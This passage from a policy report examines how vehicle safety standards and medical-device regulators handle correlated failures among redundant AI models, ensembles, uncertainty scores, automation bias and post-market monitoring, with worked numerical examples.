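| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | One possible remedy for weak performance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, listed for revision | Covered in guidance, according to the 2024 draft |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Optional, but the safety case must justify any claim of independence |
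| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary | Part of the developer's wider safety argument |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Named as an example |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Assessed through the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Named as examples, with an explanation required if used |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, not yet fully in effect | Not prescribed |
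| US federal rules | Self-certification and recalls | Encouraged in voluntary guidance |

None of the rules described here sets a maximum error correlation between trained models or gives a standard method of measuring it. Their numerical targets cover other things. For ASIL D, for example, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. If a network misreads a clear image, the mistake does not count toward that target because no hardware has failed.

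IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics on which ISO 26262 builds, comes closest to providing a method for estimating how often redundant channels fail together. Engineers score a pair of hardware channels on a checklist, giving credit for measures such as separate cables and different technologies. They use the score to estimate the share of failures that will affect both channels, typically between 1% and 10% for sensors. When failures are rare, this share is about the same as the error correlation. Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar detectors had a correlation of 0.16 at close range and 0.51 beyond 50 metres, so applying the checklist's figures to neural networks could be far too optimistic. The checklist also predates modern networks and does not cover shared images or labels.

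The EU regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of driving for the whole vehicle, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, this is about half the rate implied by Gottschalk and colleagues' best case for German drivers. To apply the target to perception, suppose that a death occurs whenever two channels fail in the same hour, and only then.

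| Error correlation | Each channel may fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 hours |
| 0.01 | 100,000 hours |
| 0.4 | 4 million hours |

Meeting the same target is more than a thousand times harder for each channel when the two channels have a correlation of 0.4 than when they are uncorrelated, so an authority cannot judge the pair by checking each channel separately.

A single legal limit on the correlation between channels' failures would probably work badly, because the correlation varies with distance, weather and type of object. A developer could meet an average limit while both channels failed in snow. Proving a very low correlation can also take as much data as testing the whole system. A more practical rule would require developers to report how many times the channels failed together in each important condition, and how many independent drives those counts came from. The UN guidance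 and the revision of ISO/PAS 8800 are both unfinished, so either could still add such a rule.

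## What do medical regulators ask of ensembles and uncertainty estimates?

Medical regulators, like vehicle regulators, mostly judge the finished product and leave its internal design to the maker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use. Most AI programs take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA's clearance letter for Saige-Dx, a program that reads mammograms, limits that finding to the uses listed in an enclosure. New types of device can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

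FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines an AI function as one that uses "one or more" models, so an ensemble inside one product counts as one device. If a program averages five networks, its maker has to show that the average works. This makes sense because only the combined answer reaches the patient. If the program also displays an uncertainty score based on how much the networks disagree, that score is a second output, and the draft advises makers to validate every output.

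### When a hospital does the combining

Suppose a hospital buys brain-scan programs from two makers and has a radiologist look again at the scan whenever either program reports a bleed. Each program has been tested only separately, by its own maker. From those results, the hospital can put an upper limit on the combined false-alarm rate, but it cannot work out how many bleeds both programs miss.

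US doctors can generally use two authorised products on the same patient, but a company that sold them as one product would need authorisation for the combination. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires the whole combination to be safe when a maker intends its device for use with others. This has little effect on makers who never planned for their products to work together.

A hospital could also add its own monitor, like Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model. US law treats such a monitor as a device function because it analyses medical images, but the rules are less settled for a hospital that builds one only for its own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of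 treating it as a commercial device or leaving it unregulated. The EU already lets hospitals make devices for their own use without the usual certification. Among other conditions, the hospital must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it may not pass the device on to another organisation.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

The FDA's guidance on AI devices was still a draft in autumn 2026. The agency had put the final version on a second-tier list in its plan for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the year ending in September 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, and makers can depart from them if they comply with the law in another way.

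The draft mentions ensembles only briefly, but a maker who followed its advice on describing models would give a reviewer a good deal of information about an ensemble. It advises the maker to describe each model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent, and to explain any ensemble method, such as bagging, and how it chose its thresholds. A diagram of how the outputs combine can help. For any pretrained component, the draft advises the maker to identify the pretraining data. A reviewer could learn from these details that all five networks in a product share an encoder. Choi and colleagues found that sharing an encoder can make models fail on the same images.

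"Uncertainty" has three meanings in this setting, and the draft is clearest about the two that concern ensembles least.

| Kind of uncertainty | Question it answers | What the draft recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How precisely did the study measure the device's accuracy? | A confidence interval for every performance estimate |
| Measurement | Would a repeat test on the same patient give the same answer? | Repeatability and reproducibility studies, where feasible |
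| Case by case | How likely is the answer for this patient to be wrong? | General advice to explain the uncertainty of outputs |

Ensemble disagreement belongs in the last row. A device can do well on the first two rows and still give no useful warning. For example, if five networks confidently mistook the same calcium deposit for a bleed on every scan, their output would be perfectly repeatable. The draft recommends explaining any calibration of the output, but it sets no standard for how many errors a doubt score should flag.

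The FDA's most useful advice for referral systems concerns image quality. Some programs reject images they classify as poor quality. The FDA warns that these may be good images of difficult cases, in which case leaving them out of the results makes the program look better than it is. It suggests reporting how many images the program rejects and recalculating performance by counting every rejected image as an error.

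The same problem arises when an ensemble refers doubtful cases. Suppose two products use the same model, which is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images. The first answers every time and is right on 90%. The second refers 100 images, including 50 of the errors, and is right on 850 of the remaining 900, or 94%. Its final accuracy over all 1,000 images depends on how well clinicians handle the referrals. It is 95% if they get all 100 right and 85% if they get them all wrong, as the worst-case calculation assumes. The draft applies that calculation only to quality control, but a hospital could reasonably ask for it from any product that refers cases.

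### Subgroups and monitoring after sale

The draft recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and scanner, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. It also warns that a model may learn a misleading cue when patients from different groups tend to come from different hospitals. The COVID-19 X-ray models had a similar flaw. The draft suggests drawing test patients from at least three US sites in different regions to make them more representative.

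Subgroup results can suggest where two products might fail together, but they cannot confirm it. If two brain-scan programs both do poorly on small bleeds, buying both may waste money. However, two programs that each miss half of the small bleeds could miss exactly the same ones or have no misses in common. Subgroups can also be too small for a firm conclusion, because the draft calls for enough patients in a subgroup only when the maker makes a specific claim about that group.

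Performance can change after sale as patients, scanners and disease patterns change. The FDA says makers should generally have a plan for detecting this, but it does not usually require them to submit the plan with a 510(k) application. It may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval. The draft suggests that a plan could track changes in the input data, how common the disease is, and users' behaviour. Changes in behaviour could include radiologists gradually coming to rely too much on a program, although the draft does not say how to measure this.

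An ensemble could contribute to such a plan, because a hospital can track disagreement among the models without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. A rise in disagreement would be a reason to investigate, but a steady level would be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since the models can make the same mistakes.

### Replacing one member

Makers often want to retrain a model after authorisation, and in the US they can ask for permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. They then do not need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, unlike its broader guidance on AI devices. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits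 and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

For an ensemble, the plan might let the maker replace one network with a retrained version of the same design. The important choice is what to test before release. Suppose a program reports a bleed if either of its two networks does, and the maker tests a replacement for the second network on 100 bleeds.

| | First network misses | Second network misses | Both miss |
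|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| After the update | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The new network is more accurate than the old one, yet the program now misses five bleeds instead of three. The update would pass if the plan required tests of only the new network, but tests of the program's combined output would reveal the extra misses. The usual focus on the whole device helps here, but less so when the two networks belong to different companies. If each company has its own plan, either can update its program without checking the effect on a hospital that uses both.

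### Software outside the device rules

US law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's final guidance from January 2026, lists four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
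3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps every imaging ensemble described so far within the device rules. A panel of language models that reads a written case could fall outside them if it suggests possible diagnoses for a condition that is not urgent. The guidance also relaxes the third condition. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* includes a warning that a language model could make a wrong recommendation that the doctor does not catch.

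The FDA takes automation bias into account when it interprets the fourth condition. According to its guidance, the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the doctor has less time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore still counts as a device. For software outside the device rules, the main protection is a doctor who can check its reasoning. Several of the mammography experiments suggest that this protection is limited, since experienced readers followed wrong suggestions even with the image in front of them.

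The guidance counts a summary of an authorised program's output, such as the number of marks on a mammogram, as medical information, which matters for hospitals that combine products. Software that only compared the written results of two mammography programs might therefore meet the first condition, though it would still have to meet the other three. A similar tool for brain bleeds would probably still count as a device because the decision is urgent.

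The rules for language models may change soon. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Draft guidance on the subject is another of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Single faults and technical redundancy in Europe

In the EU, diagnostic software usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments appoint to check products. The Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. It also requires makers to reduce the risks from a "single fault condition" as far as possible.

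If one of an ensemble's five networks crashes, the program might continue with four. The maker would then have to check that the program's thresholds still work, because a rule that refers a case when two of five networks disagree means something different with four. If all five networks run on one server, a single fault could stop them all.

This rule is harder to apply to a labelling mistake that all five networks learned, because every part of the software is working as designed. ISO 26262 has a similar gap for vehicles. The European requirement for reliable performance still applies, but a maker can meet it with good average results, without analysing shared errors.

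The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows makers to achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions" such as back-up plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, as it is in the EU's vehicle rules. The article does not define redundancy or specify how different the redundant parts must be, so five copies of one design might qualify.

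Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness may not be enough. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who knew that an AI had already read the images corrected more of its errors but also dismissed some of its correct findings. The Act does not require makers to measure either effect.

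The Act's rules on monitoring after sale are more relevant to hospitals that use several products. Makers must monitor their systems and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. A regulator could use this provision to ask whether two programs in one hospital miss the same patients, but it does not explicitly require makers to count such cases.

These duties do not yet apply. After the postponement in July 2026, they are due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028. For systems that the Act lists as high-risk by their use, including those that sort emergency patients by urgency, the date is December 2, 2027. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply to them only through device legislation.

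### Estimating the risk of a missed diagnosis

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Manufacturers who follow it identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce those that are too high, and keep checking for risks after the device is sold. The FDA's draft guidance recommends using the standard with AAMI CR34971, which adapts it to AI and covers problems such as biased data and users trusting a system too much.

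Shared errors affect the estimate of likelihood. If a program assists a radiologist, a missed bleed can harm a patient when both overlook it. In the Stockholm study, the first radiologist missed 13.6% of bleeds and system C missed 9.7%. A maker who assumed these errors were independent would multiply the two rates and expect both to miss 1.3% of bleeds. Both missed 4.0%, three times as many, so the maker would badly underestimate the risk. ISO 14971 requires an estimate but does not prescribe how to make it, and the standard has no direct equivalent of vehicle engineers' dependent failure analysis.

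ISO 14971 also ranks ways to reduce risk. A safer design comes first, then a protective measure such as an alarm, and then information for the user. A warning in the manual that radiologists should not rely on the program falls into this last and weakest category. The FDA similarly cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

The principles for good machine learning practice, which regulators in the US, Canada and Britain published in 2021, advise makers to test the performance of the human and the AI together. For programs that help doctors read images, the FDA's draft says the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors with and without the program. Such a study can detect automation bias only if the results separate the cases the program got right from those it got wrong.

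Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 reporting checklist for clinical trials of AI, researchers should describe any analysis of the AI's errors or justify not doing one. The checklist doesn't cover how many of those errors the clinicians repeated.

### Local tests and permanent monitoring

A product may perform differently in a new hospital, so five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advised hospitals in 2024 to test AI tools locally and keep monitoring them. Local tests can reveal an incompatible scanner or a large loss of accuracy, but they are usually too small to measure joint failures. The Stockholm researchers needed 3,902 scans to find 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A test of 500 similar scans would contain about three such bleeds.

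Permanent monitoring would gradually collect more cases. According to Fang and colleagues, most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring, and hospitals that do check their programs usually review a small number of cases by hand. Besides asking policymakers to consider making monitoring a condition of deployment, their policy brief makes three proposals:

- A vendor with several AI products should designate at least one core system to enforce safety standards across all of them.
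- An independent body may be needed to oversee monitoring, because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work.
- The American College of Radiology, which is developing an accreditation process for AI, could include real-time monitoring in it.

Independent oversight is important because a vendor that builds its own monitor may use the same data and labels for both the monitor and the product. The monitor would then probably make the same mistakes as the product. An outside monitor avoids some of this overlap but needs labelled scans for each new task, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge could be difficult for hospitals with few resources. In their tests, four or five networks gave the best results. Most of the benefit of extra training data came from the first quarter of the dataset, so a smaller set might be enough.

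The brief does not propose testing whether a monitor and a product miss the same patients. Without such a test, a hospital could meet a monitoring requirement with a monitor that rarely disagrees with the product when the product is wrong. An accreditation body could address this by asking for the monitor's results on a set of the product's known errors.

### What a public summary can leave out

Hospitals cannot see most of what a maker may submit to the FDA, because the public summaries leave it out, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's list of authorised products. The 2025 draft recommends that future summaries include more about the AI, but a maker could follow that advice and still not mention an ensemble. The table shows an invented summary for a program that averages five networks to find brain bleeds.

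| Recommended content | What the summary might say | What a hospital still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Class of model | Convolutional neural network | That there are five networks, or whether they share an encoder |
| Training and test data | 20,000 scans from four hospitals, with patients' age and sex | Whether all five networks trained on the same scans and labels |
| Statistical confidence and uncertainty, if applicable | Sensitivity of 92%, with a 95% interval of 88% to 95% | How often all five agree on a wrong answer |
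| Plans for updates | Retraining under an authorised plan | Whether an update changes which bleeds the program misses |

FDA reviewers should be able to fill most of the first two gaps, since the draft recommends that the application describe each model and its data. Filling the last two gaps would require results that the draft does not specifically request. Makers can also leave trade secrets out of a public summary, and some may consider the number and design of their networks to be trade secrets.

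Another gap is the errors a program shares with other makers' products. No single maker can fill this gap completely, because it would have to test its program against every competitor's. Regulators or radiology societies could keep a confidential set of test scans and run every authorised program on it. They could then publish how many bleeds both programs in each pair missed, without revealing the scans or the programs' designs. They would need to replace the scans regularly so that makers did not gradually tune their products to the set.

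### Must a second reader fail on different patients?

None of the US or European rules described here requires a maker to show that a second model or reader fails on different patients from the first. The AI Act comes closest in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule does not cover diagnosis, and the Act does not require anyone to check whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

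Makers often already have the data. The FDA's draft recommends comparing a diagnostic device with a clinician, another device or standard care on the same patients, so that neither is tested on easier cases. A reader study also records each doctor's answer and the program's answer for every case.

| What the program does | Cancers | Missed by readers without it | Missed by readers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
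| Marks the cancer | 180 | 18 | 11 |
| Does not mark it | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| All cancers | 200 | 30 | 26 |

The bottom row shows sensitivity rising from 85% to 87%, a result that could support authorisation. But in the row above it, readers without the program miss 12 of the 20 cancers that the program does not mark, compared with three if their errors were independent of the program's. With the program, they miss 15. A regulator could ask makers to publish all three rows, which would require no additional patients or readings.

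Twenty cancers are too few to show reliably that the program made readers worse on the cases it missed. The 95% interval for the share of these cancers that readers missed is about 39% to 78% without the program and 53% to 89% with it. A more precise estimate would require a larger study or one that deliberately included more of the program's misses, as the 2004 mammography experiment did. Adding misses would exaggerate how often the program fails, so a maker would also need to report results from an ordinary mix of patients.
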